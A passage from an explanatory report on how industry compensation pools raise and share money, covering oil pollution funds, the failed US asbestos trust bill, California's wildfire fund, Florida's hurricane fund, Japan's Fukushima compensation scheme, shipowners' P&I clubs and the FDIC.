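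Oil receivers finance both funds, and governments run them. Receivers below the 150,000-tonne threshold owe nothing. In November 2025 the 1992 Fund's members approved levies of £34.5 million, payable by March 2026. That is about 2.4 pence for each of the 1.43 billion tonnes of oil that member states reported for 2024. Indian receivers, with 17% of the oil, would together owe about £6 million at that rate.

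The Indian government argues in its *Review of 1992 Civil Liability and Fund Conventions* (2025) that the burden is too concentrated, because ten countries supplied nearly 73% of contributions in 2023 although the benefits are global. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, suffered a spill from the *Gulfstream* in 2024 and received no contributing oil that year. India also argues that exempting small receivers could make them careless about the ships they use. This second argument is weak, because at 2.4 pence a tonne, a receiver just below the threshold avoids a bill of about £3,600, which is unlikely to affect its choice of tanker.

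Shipowners also have a complaint about how costs are divided. Under two voluntary agreements, they and the oil receivers review the division every ten years and are supposed to correct it if either side has borne more than 60%. IOPC Funds (2025) records that the 2016 review found shipowners had borne 86%, but the parties did nothing because the claims from one large spill, the *Hebei Spirit*, were still open. The next review was due in 2026. A rule that two industries will share costs "broadly" does little to determine the actual split when most spills are small enough for the shipowner's tier to cover.

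### Missing reports and unpaid invoices

The oil funds depend on governments for their list of payers. Each year a member state must report the names and addresses of its large receivers and how much oil each one took in. The funds' secretariat then invoices the receivers directly. If a receiver doesn't pay, its government must enforce payment under national law, but the government does not owe the money itself unless it has volunteered to. In the American nuclear pool, by contrast, a federal agency guarantees the payments.

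At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding. The Dominican Republic and Syria had never sent one, in 26 and 16 years of membership respectively. The missing reports account for relatively little lost money. IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) estimates that by October 2025 the secretariat had reports for 97% of the oil it expected for 2024, and that 17 of the late reporters would have nothing to declare. The largest missing report was from Iran, which had received 16 million tonnes the year before. Iran also had trouble paying because international sanctions blocked its contributions, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*.

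When a state is two years behind with its reports, or one of its receivers is two years behind with payments, the 1992 Fund holds back compensation for that government's own cleanup costs. Fishermen, hotels and other private victims are still eligible. IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026) lists 15 states in this position in February 2026. Thirty-six states could not sit on the committee that oversees claims or nominate members of the audit body.

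The director can also send invoices based on estimates, and since 2025 the secretariat has systematically checked reports against commercial trade data. IOPC Funds' *Measures Encouraging the Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) explains that a state already had a treaty duty to cover any loss caused by its failure to report. There was no penalty for ignoring that duty, but in November 2025 the members agreed to withhold payments over such losses too. One delegation objected that the treaties give no power to withhold payment on valid claims.

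The sanctions seem to have had some effect. Panama and Senegal each sent in about six years of overdue reports in 2025. But withholding compensation hurts a government only when it has a spill to clean up. Russia was in that position after two tankers more than fifty years old broke apart near the Kerch Strait in December 2024. Contributions from Russia were more than two years overdue, so any claim by its government would have to wait until they were paid. By November 2025 the government had not decided whether to apply for compensation.

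### The asbestos fund that failed in the Senate

Oil importers and insurers are still in business when they are charged. Congress faced a harder problem with asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral once common in insulation, whose fibres can cause cancer decades after someone breathes them in. By the time Congress considered the asbestos bill, many of the companies responsible had stopped using the mineral, and lawsuits had driven more than 70 firms into bankruptcy, according to the National Taxpayers Union.

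The Fairness in Asbestos Injury Resolution Act, introduced in 2005 as S. 852, would have taken most asbestos claims out of the courts and paid them from a single fund of about $140 billion. *Senate Report 109-97* argued that victims would no longer have to find a solvent company to blame. They would only have to show that they met the medical and exposure rules. Awards would have ranged from $25,000 to $1.1 million across nine disease categories.

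The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, set out where the money would come from.

| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Companies that had spent more than $1 million on asbestos lawsuits | $90 billion |
| Insurers that had paid more than $1 million on asbestos claims | $46 billion |
| Existing trusts for victims of bankrupt companies | About $7.5 billion |
| Credits that companies and insurers could deduct | About –$4 billion |
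| Most the fund could collect | About $140 billion |

The bill divided the companies into tiers according to their past spending on asbestos lawsuits. The largest would have paid up to $27.5 million a year for up to 30 years (Congressional Research Service, 2005), or at most $825 million each. A separate commission would have handled the insurers' contributions.

Auditors can check past spending, but it is a poor guide to what a company still owes. A firm that had already settled most of its claims could face the same assessment as one with thousands still to come, and the first firm would rather face its remaining claims in court. Some medium-sized companies and insurers opposed the bill on these grounds. Under the $1 million threshold, a company just below the line would also owe nothing, while one just above it would owe payments for decades.

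The other dispute was over whether $140 billion would be enough. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of Potential Claims Under S. 852* (2005) put valid claims at $120 billion to $150 billion over about 50 years, excluding interest and administration. Contributions would have been spread roughly equally over 30 years, so the fund would have had to borrow if claims came in faster than contributions. Bates White, a consulting firm, estimated that claims could exceed $300 billion, in which case the fund could have paid less than 47 cents on the dollar.

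The budget office criticised the Bates White study but acknowledged limits in its own estimate. Insurance Journal's *Fed Study Raises Doubts About Proposed Asbestos Trust Fund* (2005) reported that the estimate did not count people with dormant lawsuits who might come forward, or possible claims by workers' families. Taxpayer groups feared that the government would end up covering any shortfall.

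In February 2006 the bill's supporters fell just short of the 60 votes they needed to overcome an objection under the Senate's budget rules, and the bill never passed. The sponsors were trying to set a total price for an unknown number of claims. A higher total would have lost them support among the companies, and a lower one would have made the fund look even less adequate. The oil funds and guaranty associations avoid part of this difficulty because they can levy another charge when claims are higher than expected.

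### Passing the charge on

Whether a company can pass a charge on to its customers depends mainly on whether its competitors also owe the charge and whether the charge rises with sales. If every seller owes 1% of the price, all of them can add 1% without losing customers to one another. But when only one seller owes a fixed sum for something it did thirty years ago, its rivals can keep their prices unchanged, so its shareholders bear the cost.

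| Pool | Charge depends on | Do competitors owe it? | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranty associations | Recent premiums | Yes, if licensed for the same kind of insurance | Policyholders, or taxpayers where there is a tax credit |
| Oil funds | Tonnes received | Yes, above the threshold and within member states | Mostly fuel buyers |
| Asbestos bill | Past spending on lawsuits | Only if they had similar lawsuits | Mostly shareholders |
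| US nuclear pool | Number of reactors | Other reactor owners, but not gas or wind generators | Shareholders, unless regulators let a utility raise its rates |

These are predictions based on how the charges work, except in Florida, where the association has told insurers how to bill their customers. They help explain why insurers have accepted guaranty associations since about 1970, while companies fought hard over the asbestos bill.

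Shipowners also spread their side of the oil bargain's cost among themselves. In 2003 an owner typically paid the first $10,000 of a claim and its club paid the rest up to $5 million. All the clubs shared anything above that, so most of a large claim fell on other shipowners even before the oil receivers had to contribute.

### Exemptions and exits

Exemptions usually go to parties that the authorities can't see or can't cheaply collect from. Small oil receivers are exempt, and so are insurers without a state licence, whose customers get no protection from the guaranty association. The model act also excludes some lines of business, including ocean marine, title and mortgage insurance. The Supplementary Fund, by contrast, treats each member state as having received at least a million tonnes of oil, so even Hungary and Slovakia, which received none, would count towards a levy.

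Some policies gain a guaranty association's protection when a licensed insurer takes them over from an insurer that was not a member. The model act lets states require the new insurer to pay a joining fee equal to what the association would have charged over the previous three years if that insurer had sold the policies itself.

An insurer can leave an association by giving up its licence. Under the model act, it still owes assessments for any company that became insolvent before the insurer left, even if the association levies them later, but it owes nothing for later insolvencies. However, most states calculate an insurer's share from its premiums in the year before the assessment, so a company that stopped selling policies two years earlier would owe nothing. South Carolina avoids this by using the year before the insolvency. Few insurers in any state are likely to exploit the loophole,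 since they would give up all their business there to avoid a 2% charge that they can usually recover.

Leaving becomes more attractive when the charge is large and hard to pass on. The asbestos bill dealt with this by basing each company's share on what it had spent before the law took effect. A manufacturer that had given up asbestos in 1975 could still have been paying in the 2030s, while a new competitor would have owed nothing. The manufacturer could not have reduced its share by closing a factory or changing its products, so its main way out would have been bankruptcy.

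## When is the money collected, and what if it runs short?

The asbestos companies would have spent thirty years paying for harm already done. Other pools either charge members years before any harm happens or wait until there are claims to pay. The timing affects how quickly victims get money and whether the firm that caused the harm still exists to contribute.

### Before the loss, after it, or by borrowing

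If one of the six firms in the earlier example causes $8 billion of harm and can pay only $3 billion, the pool must cover the remaining $5 billion.

In a pre-funded pool, each of the six firms has already paid in about $833 million, including the firm at fault, so the pool can pay claims at once even if that firm goes bankrupt. But if the fund earns 3% a year and the firms' investors could earn 10% elsewhere, keeping $5 billion in the fund costs them $350 million a year. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year, that is seven times the pool's expected annual payout of $50 million. The fund also takes years to fill, and it may turn out much too small or much too large.

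A post-funded pool costs its members almost nothing until an accident happens. The five surviving firms then owe $1 billion each, and the firm at fault pays nothing if it is bankrupt. The same accident may also have weakened the other firms' finances. If two of the five cannot pay, the other three must pay $1.67 billion each, or the victims will receive $2 billion less than they are owed.

Borrowing solves part of this problem. The pool issues $5 billion of bonds soon after the accident, pays the victims, and charges its members until it has repaid the bonds. At 5% interest over ten years, repayment costs $648 million a year, or about $130 million for each of the five members. Together they pay nearly $1.5 billion in interest, but none has to raise $1 billion in a bad year. Lenders will buy the bonds only if they believe that the members, or their customers, will still be there to pay in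 year ten.

| Design | Each firm pays before the accident | Each surviving firm pays after it | The firm at fault pays the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-funded | $833 million | Nothing, if the fund is big enough | $833 million |
| Post-funded | Nothing | $1 billion at once | Nothing, if bankrupt |
| Borrow, then charge | Nothing | $130 million a year for ten years | Nothing, if bankrupt |

The yearly limits on American nuclear assessments also spread the cost, but they make the victims wait.

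A firm that joins a pool when the fund is full benefits from money other firms paid in, unless it has to pay a joining fee. If the pool is in debt, a new firm has to help pay for an accident that happened before it joined.

### How California filled its wildfire fund

California can hold electric utilities strictly liable for fires their equipment starts. After Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) went bankrupt over such claims, the legislature created the California Wildfire Fund in July 2019 through AB 1054. The fund reimburses the state's three big investor-owned utilities for fire claims above a retention of $1 billion a year. The California Earthquake Authority runs it, and the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), a nine-member state body, oversees it and publishes its accounts.

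The law aimed for about $21 billion of claim-paying capacity from two sources. Shareholders of the three utilities paid $7.5 billion at the start and have since added a combined $300 million a year, which the companies may not pass on to customers. Customers pay $902.4 million a year through a charge on their electricity bills that runs until 2036. That averages around $78 a year for each of about 11.5 million customers, including businesses.

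Even this pool had to borrow on its first day. The state lent it $2 billion in August 2019 at 2.35% interest, and the fund finished repaying the loan in April 2023. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric made their initial payments in September 2019, but PG&E, which owed $4.8 billion, did not pay until July 2020. When PG&E's equipment started the Kincade fire in October 2019, the fund held about $2.7 billion from the other two utilities plus the state's $2 billion. PG&E was also bankrupt at the time. Under the law, the fund pays no more than 40% of each eligible claim from a fire that began while the utility was insolvent, so PG&E expects $130 million for Kincade instead of $325 million.

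By 30 June 2026 the fund had received $14.7 billion, with $9.6 billion from shareholders and $5.1 billion from customers. It held $15.1 billion in cash and investments, more than three-quarters of it in US Treasury securities, and earned about 3% a year. It had paid out $1.13 billion in seven years. The rest of the $21 billion depends largely on charges that customers have yet to pay. The state's Department of Water Resources can issue bonds against those charges but had issued none by 30 June 2026.

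Compensation has not always been quick, even with a full fund. The fund pays the utility rather than the victims, and only after the utility has settled more than $1 billion of claims. PG&E passed that threshold for the Kincade fire in February 2025, more than five years after the fire, and for the 2021 Dixie fire in June 2024. Until then, victims of both fires depended on PG&E to settle claims promptly and pay them with its own cash.

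### When a utility has to repay

The fund's money is an advance until the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the companies, decides whether the utility behaved prudently. The utility applies for this review after settling all or nearly all of the claims. If the commission finds that the utility acted as a reasonable utility would have, the utility owes nothing. If not, the commission can disallow some or all of the costs, and the utility must repay the fund for those costs.

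Two rules favour the utility. A company with a valid state safety certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably unless another party raises "serious doubt" about its conduct. The law also caps repayment, at about $4.3 billion in Edison's case. The cap applies unless the fund's administrator finds that the company acted with conscious or wilful disregard for other people's rights and safety. If Edison drew $20 billion and the commission disallowed every dollar, the fund would get back about a fifth under the cap.

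Nobody knows yet how strictly the commission will apply this test. PG&E submitted the first application, for the Kincade and Dixie fires, in November 2025. A year later, the commission published a proposed decision that would let PG&E recover its costs, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *New Filings* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026) reported that the proposal rejected consumer advocates' claims of negligence and would spare the company most of the cost. The commissioners had not voted by late November. If they adopt the proposal, the fund will probably get back little or nothing for the only two fires it has paid for so far.

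### What the Eaton fire could cost

The Eaton fire, which began on 7 January 2025 near Altadena in Los Angeles County, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Investigators have not finished, but Edison International (2026), the parent of Southern California Edison, said in its July accounts that the utility's equipment was probably associated with the start of the fire. An idle power line may have become live during the windstorm. In September 2025 a court approved the dismissal of a lawsuit that Edison had settled, which legally qualified the fire for coverage by the fund.

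There is still no official estimate of the total. Edison had recorded $1.6 billion in settlements by 30 June 2026 and expected $645 million of that from the fund. It told investors that it could not yet give even a range for what remained. The California Catastrophe Response Council has collected estimates of the insured damage from this fire alone:

| Source | Insured damage from the Eaton fire |
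|---|---|
| Moody's | $7 billion to $12 billion |
| Verisk | $8 billion to $10 billion |
| Property Claim Services, as reported | $15.2 billion |
| Milliman | $13.7 billion to $22.8 billion |

Home insurers that have paid their policyholders can claim the money from Edison. The first two to settle accepted an average of about 55 cents on the dollar. If all the others settled at that rate, the insurers' claims would total between $3.9 billion and $12.5 billion.

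Edison also owes money to people for uninsured losses, injuries and deaths, and public agencies have claims too. By 30 October 2026, its voluntary compensation programme had offered about $1.1 billion to some 8,000 claimants, an average of about $137,000, and had paid over $625 million, according to T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026). DiGangi (2026), in *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*, counts 38,000 plaintiffs in about 2,000 lawsuits. If they received the same average, the total would be around $5.2 billion, though people who chose to sue may have larger losses. The first jury trial is not due until January 2027.

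On these rough figures, the $21 billion that Edison says is available might be enough, but the fund's managers are less confident. Their chief financial officer told the council in May that the fire could empty the fund, and in August they wrote in their draft annual report that the claims might well exceed the fund's capacity.

If that happens, Edison remains liable to the victims, and it can ask the commission to let it charge customers for whatever it spent prudently. The Los Angeles Times reports that Edison's bills rose 1.5% in October 2026 after the commission let it recover from customers most of the damage costs of the 2018 Woolsey fire, which began before the fund existed.

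So far shareholders have directly paid very little of the cost of the Eaton fire. Of the $1.6 billion recorded by June, $917 million came from self-insurance that customers finance, and most of the rest will come from the fund. The after-tax charge to earnings was $9 million. But shareholders had already put almost $2.5 billion into the fund in 2019, since a pre-funded pool is designed to collect money before a loss.

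The managers had time to prepare. In early 2025 they sold about $4 billion of investments to have cash ready, and made a small profit on the sales. In 2026 they agreed to advance money to Edison in weekly payments once its settlements pass $1 billion. Without these advances, Edison might have delayed settlements, or borrowed at a higher rate and charged customers for the interest.

### A second account with no money in it

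The Eaton fire left the fund with too little money to commit to another big fire. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 254, which closed the original account to fires that start after 19 September. A new "continuation account" of up to $18 billion covers later fires and will receive whatever remains of the original account.

| Source of the $18 billion | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on electricity customers | $9 billion | 2036 to 2045 |
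| Shareholders, $300 million a year | $5.1 billion | 2029 to 2045 |
| Extra payment by shareholders, if claims require it | $3.9 billion | Only after a further decision |

The new account was still empty in August 2026. If a utility caused a disaster in 2027, the account would have to borrow against shareholder payments that begin in December 2029 and customer charges that begin in January 2036. The law lets the Department of Water Resources issue up to $9 billion of bonds for this, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The fund's financial advisers want the legislature to state plainly that the account can also pledge the shareholders' future payments to lenders.

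Under SB 254, the managers may start the process either when a utility reports a likely claim or when the fund's finances warrant it. They intend to use the second route rather than wait for a fire. Starting early would let regulators approve the customer charge and the bonds in calm conditions, when borrowing should cost less. The managers' power to start the process also lapses at the end of 2028.

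Even $18 billion may not last. A state study completed in April 2026 estimated that the fund would need $36 billion for a 75% chance of surviving twenty years. In September 2025, Standard & Poor's cut the credit rating of Southern California Edison, a member of the pool, to BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* reports that a primary reason was that the fund was smaller than expected. It also reports that poorer households spend two to five times as large a share of their income on wildfire charges as richer ones, so doubling the fund through electricity bills would be hard on them. By 30 October 2026, the state had not agreed on a more permanent arrangement.

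### How Florida paid for eight hurricanes

Florida's Hurricane Catastrophe Fund collects premiums every year. The state never expected those savings to cover its worst hurricane season, so the fund relies on its power to borrow for the rest. Florida created it in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew had caused over $15 billion in insured losses and bankrupted at least 11 insurers. Unlike the state's guaranty association, which acts after an insurer fails, the fund is meant to prevent failures.

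All but the smallest home insurers in the state must join the fund, which had 138 members in 2025. Each insurer chooses whether the fund covers 45%, 75% or 90% of its hurricane losses above its retention, the amount it must bear first. In an example from the fund's *2025 Annual Report*, an insurer that pays a $1 million premium for 90% cover bears the first $7.8 million of its losses and can then receive up to $13.2 million. Retentions across all insurers totaled $10.7 billion, and the fund could owe at most $17 billion for one season.

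Premiums bring in about $1.3 billion a year, so the fund would need thirteen years without a storm to save $17 billion. At the end of 2025 it had $9.66 billion of its own and another $3.25 billion it had borrowed before any storm. Borrowing early lets the fund pay quickly, but it owes interest even in quiet years. That left about $4.1 billion of the $17 billion to borrow after a very bad season. Its advisers thought lenders would provide up to $7.1 billion within twelve months.

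To repay bonds, the fund can levy an emergency assessment on most property and casualty insurance in Florida, including car insurance. The maximum is 6% of premiums for one year's storms and 10% for several years' storms together. Those premiums came to $92.1 billion in 2025, so a 1% assessment would raise about $920 million a year. If a $17 billion season used up the fund's own money, the fund would ultimately have to finance $7.3 billion. Repaying that over ten years at 5% interest would take an assessment of about 1%.

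Florida used this power after eight hurricanes in 2004 and 2005. The fund paid insurers $3.9 billion for the 2004 season and $5.5 billion for 2005, nearly all of that second amount for Hurricane Wilma. By late 2006 it expected to end the year with only $1 billion. It sold bonds and, starting in 2007, charged policyholders 1% of their premiums.

The claims kept growing for years, and in April 2010, nearly five years after Wilma, state officials approved up to $710 million in further bonds for the 2005 storms. Policyholders were then paying about $60 a year and would pay an estimated $18 more (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). The charge rose to 1.3% in 2011 and had raised $2.9 billion by May 2014 (PropertyCasualty360, 2014). It ended on 1 January 2015, 18 months early (FlaglerLive, 2014).

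Policyholders paid for eight years, starting more than a year after the last of the storms. They included drivers who owned no house and people who had since moved to Florida. Citizens, the state-backed home insurer, levied a separate charge for the same storms, at 1.4% from 2007 and 1% from 2011. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that this charge would end in June 2015. Together, the two charges added 2.4% to a homeowner's premium in 2007. That is a noticeable sum, but the alternative was to collect several billion dollars from insurers in 2006, just after two terrible years for them.

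The fund then promised more than it could be sure of borrowing. In 2007 the legislature let insurers buy extra cover, and the fund's maximum obligation rose to $27.8 billion for the 2008 season, about ten times its projected balance of $2.8 billion. To pay that in full, the fund would have had to sell $25 billion of bonds during the financial crisis, when bonds were hard to sell. The state does not guarantee the fund's debts, so beyond its balance the fund could have paid insurers only what it managed to borrow.

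Florida was lucky that the fund paid for no hurricanes between 2005 and 2017. Legislators phased out the extra cover from 2009, raised premiums to build up cash, and later froze the fund's maximum payout at $17 billion unless it had capacity to spare. They also required the fund to pro-rate its payments to insurers if the money ran short. The balance had reached $15 billion when Hurricane Irma hit in 2017 and cost the fund $7.5 billion. At the end of 2025, the fund's only debts were the bonds it had sold in advance.

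### Japan builds a pool after the accident

Japan had no industry pool when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable without limit but had only ¥120 billion of financial security for the site. Because private insurance excluded earthquakes, the government paid that sum under an indemnity contract. In April TEPCO began making provisional payments of ¥1 million to evacuated families, but it clearly could not pay the full bill and stay solvent.

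Bankruptcy would have left victims competing with TEPCO's lenders for its assets, and the company still had to supply Tokyo with electricity and bring the reactors under control. In August 2011 parliament passed a law creating what is now the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government put in ¥7 billion of capital, and the country's nuclear companies together put in another ¥7 billion. This was tiny compared with the damage, and most of the money came from the state.

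The government gives the corporation bonds that pay no interest. When TEPCO needs money for compensation, the corporation cashes some of the bonds at the Treasury and passes the proceeds to TEPCO as a grant, so the company does not have to record a matching debt. The corporation then collects contributions from the industry over many years and returns the money to the Treasury. Taxpayers pay the interest on what the government borrows in the meantime.

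All nuclear operators owe a yearly general contribution, which also pays for the protection the pool would give them after another accident. For most of the 2010s the total was ¥163 billion a year, and TEPCO owed about a third of it. Operators can pass this on to customers through electricity prices. TEPCO also owes a special contribution, which it may not pass on. The corporation sets that amount each year according to what TEPCO can afford, and for the first two years it was zero.

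The other companies were in a poor financial position to help. From September 2013 to August 2015 no Japanese reactor was running, so they owed contributions on plants that earned nothing while they paid for fossil fuel to replace the lost power. Members of a post-funded pool often owe money when they are least able to pay, and this was an extreme case. Japan got through it because the state advanced the cash and could wait decades for repayment.

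The government raised the limit on its bonds repeatedly as the bill grew.

| Year of decision | Limit on state bonds |
|---|---|
| 2011 | ¥5 trillion |
| 2013 | ¥9 trillion |
| 2016 | ¥13.5 trillion |
| 2023 | ¥15.4 trillion |

The last figure, a little over $100 billion at the time, is nearly 130 times the security that TEPCO had held for the plant. It includes ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥4 trillion for decontamination and ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil, but not the cost of dismantling the reactors. TEPCO's payments had passed ¥10 trillion by 2023.

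The industry's contributions are meant to repay only the compensation. At ¥163 billion a year, the general contributions alone would take 56 years to raise ¥9.2 trillion. The government expects to recover the decontamination money from the profit on selling the TEPCO shares that the corporation bought for ¥1 trillion in 2012, when it took control of the company. A profit of ¥4 trillion would require selling the shares for ¥5 trillion. Public funds cover the soil storage.

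In 2020 the government also began collecting ¥2.4 trillion over forty years through electricity grid fees. Japan had no pre-funded pool, and the government argued that operators should have been saving for an accident since the 1960s and that customers had enjoyed cheaper power because operators had not. Almost everyone who buys electricity now pays, including customers of new companies that have never sold nuclear power and people too young to have bought any before 2011.

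### Who covered the shortfall

| Pool | Money at hand | Response | Who pays, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | About $12 billion at the start of 2025 | Closed the account to new fires and planned a second one | Customers and shareholders, until 2045 |
| Florida | About $1 billion by late 2006 | Sold bonds | Most policyholders, from 2007 to 2014 |
| Japan | ¥120 billion in 2011 | Advanced state money and set up a pool | Nuclear operators, electricity customers and taxpayers, for decades |

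In each case the authorities found a large group of people who could hardly avoid the charge. A household can change its insurer or electricity supplier, but it usually still has to pay. That made the future income reliable enough for Florida to borrow against, and California hopes to do the same. An assessment on a handful of companies would be worth less to a lender, because one merger or bankruptcy could remove a large part of the income.

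Only Japan kept increasing the money to match the damage, which it could do because the state was lending it. Florida's fund would have reduced its payments to insurers, much as the oil funds pro-rate claims, but the insurers would still have owed their policyholders in full. Some insurers would probably have failed and passed their claims to the guaranty association, which would have charged many of the same policyholders again.

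One advantage of California's advance fund was that Edison's shareholders had paid their share before anyone knew which company would have the next major fire. Japan had to keep TEPCO in business so that it could contribute. But both governments limited what the responsible company would pay afterwards. California set a cap, and Japan charged TEPCO only what it could afford.

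## How is each member's share calculated?

The members of a pool have to divide among themselves whatever the responsible company does not pay. Most formulas start from one of four measures: the number of members or plants, the volume of business, past losses, or an estimate of risk. Whichever measure a pool chooses, its members will look for ways to lower their bills, and some of those ways do not improve safety.

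### Four ways to divide $900 million

In the table below, *B* is the bill and *n* is the number of members. For each member, *v* is its volume, *c* is the cost of its past claims and *w* is a multiplier for its estimated risk. Σ means the total for all members.

| Formula | A member pays | Rewards | How a member can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | *B* ÷ *n* | Being large | Merge, or have several plants count as one |
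| Volume | *B* × *v* ÷ Σ*v* | Doing less of the measured activity | Under-report, or move business to an exempt party |
| Past losses | *B* × *c* ÷ Σ*c* | Having few claims | Keep claims out of the record, or start again as a new company |
| Estimated risk | *B* × *wv* ÷ Σ*wv* | Scoring well | Improve the score without reducing the risk, or lobby for a lower multiplier |

The US nuclear pool charges a flat amount per reactor, and the oil funds charge by volume. To see how much the choice matters, suppose three members with 60%, 30% and 10% of an industry's volume together have to pay $900 million.

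| Member's volume | Flat share | Volume share | Risk multiplier | Share by volume and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $300 million | $540 million | 0.5 | $337.5 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $270 million | 1 | $337.5 million |
| 10% | $300 million | $90 million | 2 | $225 million |

The last column is each member's volume times its risk multiplier, which gives 30, 30 and 20. These add up to 80, so the largest member owes 30/80 of the bill.

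Under flat shares, the smallest member owes more than three times what it would owe by volume. Flat shares also encourage mergers, which would not change what companies owe in total under volume shares. If the two smaller members combined under flat shares, the two remaining companies would owe $450 million each. The merged company would pay $150 million less than its two halves would have paid separately, and the largest member would pay $150 million more.

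Volume shares don't account for safety, so the largest member owes $540 million even if it is by far the most careful. Risk multipliers can correct for this, but members can dispute them. If the smallest member persuaded the pool to lower its multiplier from 2 to 1, its bill would fall from $225 million to about $129 million, and the other two would each owe about $48 million more, giving them a reason to challenge the lower rating. Their challenge helps if they know something about the smallest member's safety, but they would have the same reason to object if the lower rating were correct.

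A formula based only on past losses can leave a member owing more than it has. If the smallest member had caused half of the industry's past claims, it would owe $450 million. If no member has had a claim yet, the formula can't determine anyone's share. The US nuclear pool would have this problem if it based shares on past calls on the pool, because there have been none.

### How shipowners' clubs share a claim

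The mutual clubs that insure shipowners' liabilities combine several of these measures. Six British clubs began sharing large claims in 1899. Today the International Group's twelve clubs cover more than 85% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and a Chinese insurer applied in October 2026 to become the thirteenth, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group’s 13th club* (2026).

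*Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), from the club Gard, sets out the limits for the policy year that began in February 2026. The American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations* explains how the clubs divide the shared part.

| Part of a claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The club that insures the ship |
| $10 million to $50 million | All clubs, by tonnage, premiums and claims record |
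| $50 million to $100 million | The ship's club pays 7.5%, and all clubs share the rest by tonnage |
| $100 million to $3.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| Above $3.35 billion | All clubs, through an extra call on shipowners |

Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion.

The formula for the $10 million to $50 million band is the most elaborate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999), which reviewed the clubs' agreements under competition law, gives the version in use at the time:

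club's share = ⅓ × (its share of claims + its share of tonnage + its share of calls).

Calls are the premiums owners pay their club. A club with 10% of the tonnage, 10% of the calls and 16% of the claims would have a 12% share, the average of the three. If it cut its claims to 4% of the total, its share would fall to 8%. The pool then adjusted the share according to whether the club had received more from the other clubs than it had paid them. The clubs still use the same three measures, though the weights may have changed.

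A good record in the pool saves a club a modest amount. West P&I's *Annual Report & Accounts 2026* (2026) puts the club's share of other clubs' claims at 7.63%, which the club considers low and attributes to its recent record. It had previously reported having over 8% of the group's premiums. Gallagher (2026), an insurance broker, estimates the pool's losses for 2025–26 at just over $300 million, and half a percentage point of that is about $1.5 million.

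Suppose a ship causes $100 million of damage and its club has an 8% share of both shared bands. The club pays the first $10 million and $3.2 million of the next $40 million. Of the last $50 million, it pays $3.75 million on its own and $3.7 million as its share of the rest. That comes to about $20.7 million, and the other eleven clubs pay $79.3 million.

The 7.5% probably gives the club a reason to keep the cost of the claim down, because a club handles its own members' claims but the other clubs pay most of any cost above $10 million. In 1999 the ship's club instead paid a 20% penalty on the part of a claim between $20 million and $30 million.

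### Rarer claims and cruder measures

Past claims are useful to the clubs because there are many of them. Between 1985 and 1995, about 20 claims a year exceeded $5 million, the threshold at the time for sharing a claim among the clubs. Only one or two a year reached the outside reinsurers, which is too few to learn much about any one club.

The clubs therefore divide the cost of reinsurance by type of ship, at a rate per gross ton. In the 1990s, tankers, which had caused about 80% of the claims at this level, paid much higher rates than other ships. By 2026, tankers carrying crude and other heavy oils paid about $0.58 a ton, the same as dry cargo ships. The rate for container ships rose 15% that year to $1.02, so the owner of a 100,000-ton container ship owed about $102,000, up from $89,000.

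Container ships had recently been expensive for the clubs. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit a bridge in Baltimore. UK P&I Club (2025) expected to contribute up to $22 million to the claim, although it did not insure the ship. A rate based on ship type makes all container ship owners pay for that accident, however careful they are. The alternative is to base each owner's rate on its own record of disasters, but most owners will never have one.

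For claims above $3.35 billion, the clubs base shares on ship size alone. They can levy an overspill call, an extra charge on shipowners for a claim that exceeds the reinsurance. For one claim, a ship's owner can owe at most 2.5% of the ship's liability limit under a 1976 treaty, which depends on its tonnage. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* (2025) puts the theoretical maximum for a single claim at $8.9 billion. For a $5 billion claim, owners would have to pay $1.65 billion.

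Skuld, one of the twelve clubs, requires owners to pay an overspill call on demand. An owner who leaves can normally pay a single closing charge and owe nothing more except any overspill calls. However, under the agreement that the European Commission reviewed in 1999, a club could deduct from its contribution whatever it could not "economically" recover from its members. This protected clubs from owing money they could not collect, but it meant that the full amount would be available only if thousands of owners could pay. By 1999, no claim had tested this.

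The limit used to be 20% rather than 2.5%, which would have allowed claims of up to about $18 billion. The Commission objected that many owners wanted less cover and that the agreement stopped clubs from offering less. The clubs lowered the limit in 1998, which reduced the maximum claim to about $4.25 billion. Shipowners who would never need $18 billion of cover for their own ships had little reason to promise it for everyone else's, although victims of a very large accident might have benefited from the higher limit.

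Inside each club, an owner's premium also depends on its claims record. This gives an owner with a bad record a reason to move, but the clubs have long made moving harder. Under the 1999 rules, a new club could not normally quote less than the owner's present club unless a committee of experts found the present club's price unreasonably high. Owners who committed themselves by the end of September had another route, but it had led to only one move since 1985. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) still provides for limits on the new club's price, normally for one year. Such rules help keep premiums tied to claims records, but they also protect clubs that charge too much.

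### How the FDIC charges banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, rates the risk of each member individually. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank and charges banks every quarter to build up its fund. Congress told it in 1991 to charge riskier banks more. Since 2011 the basic calculation has been

assessment = rate × (average total assets − average tangible equity).

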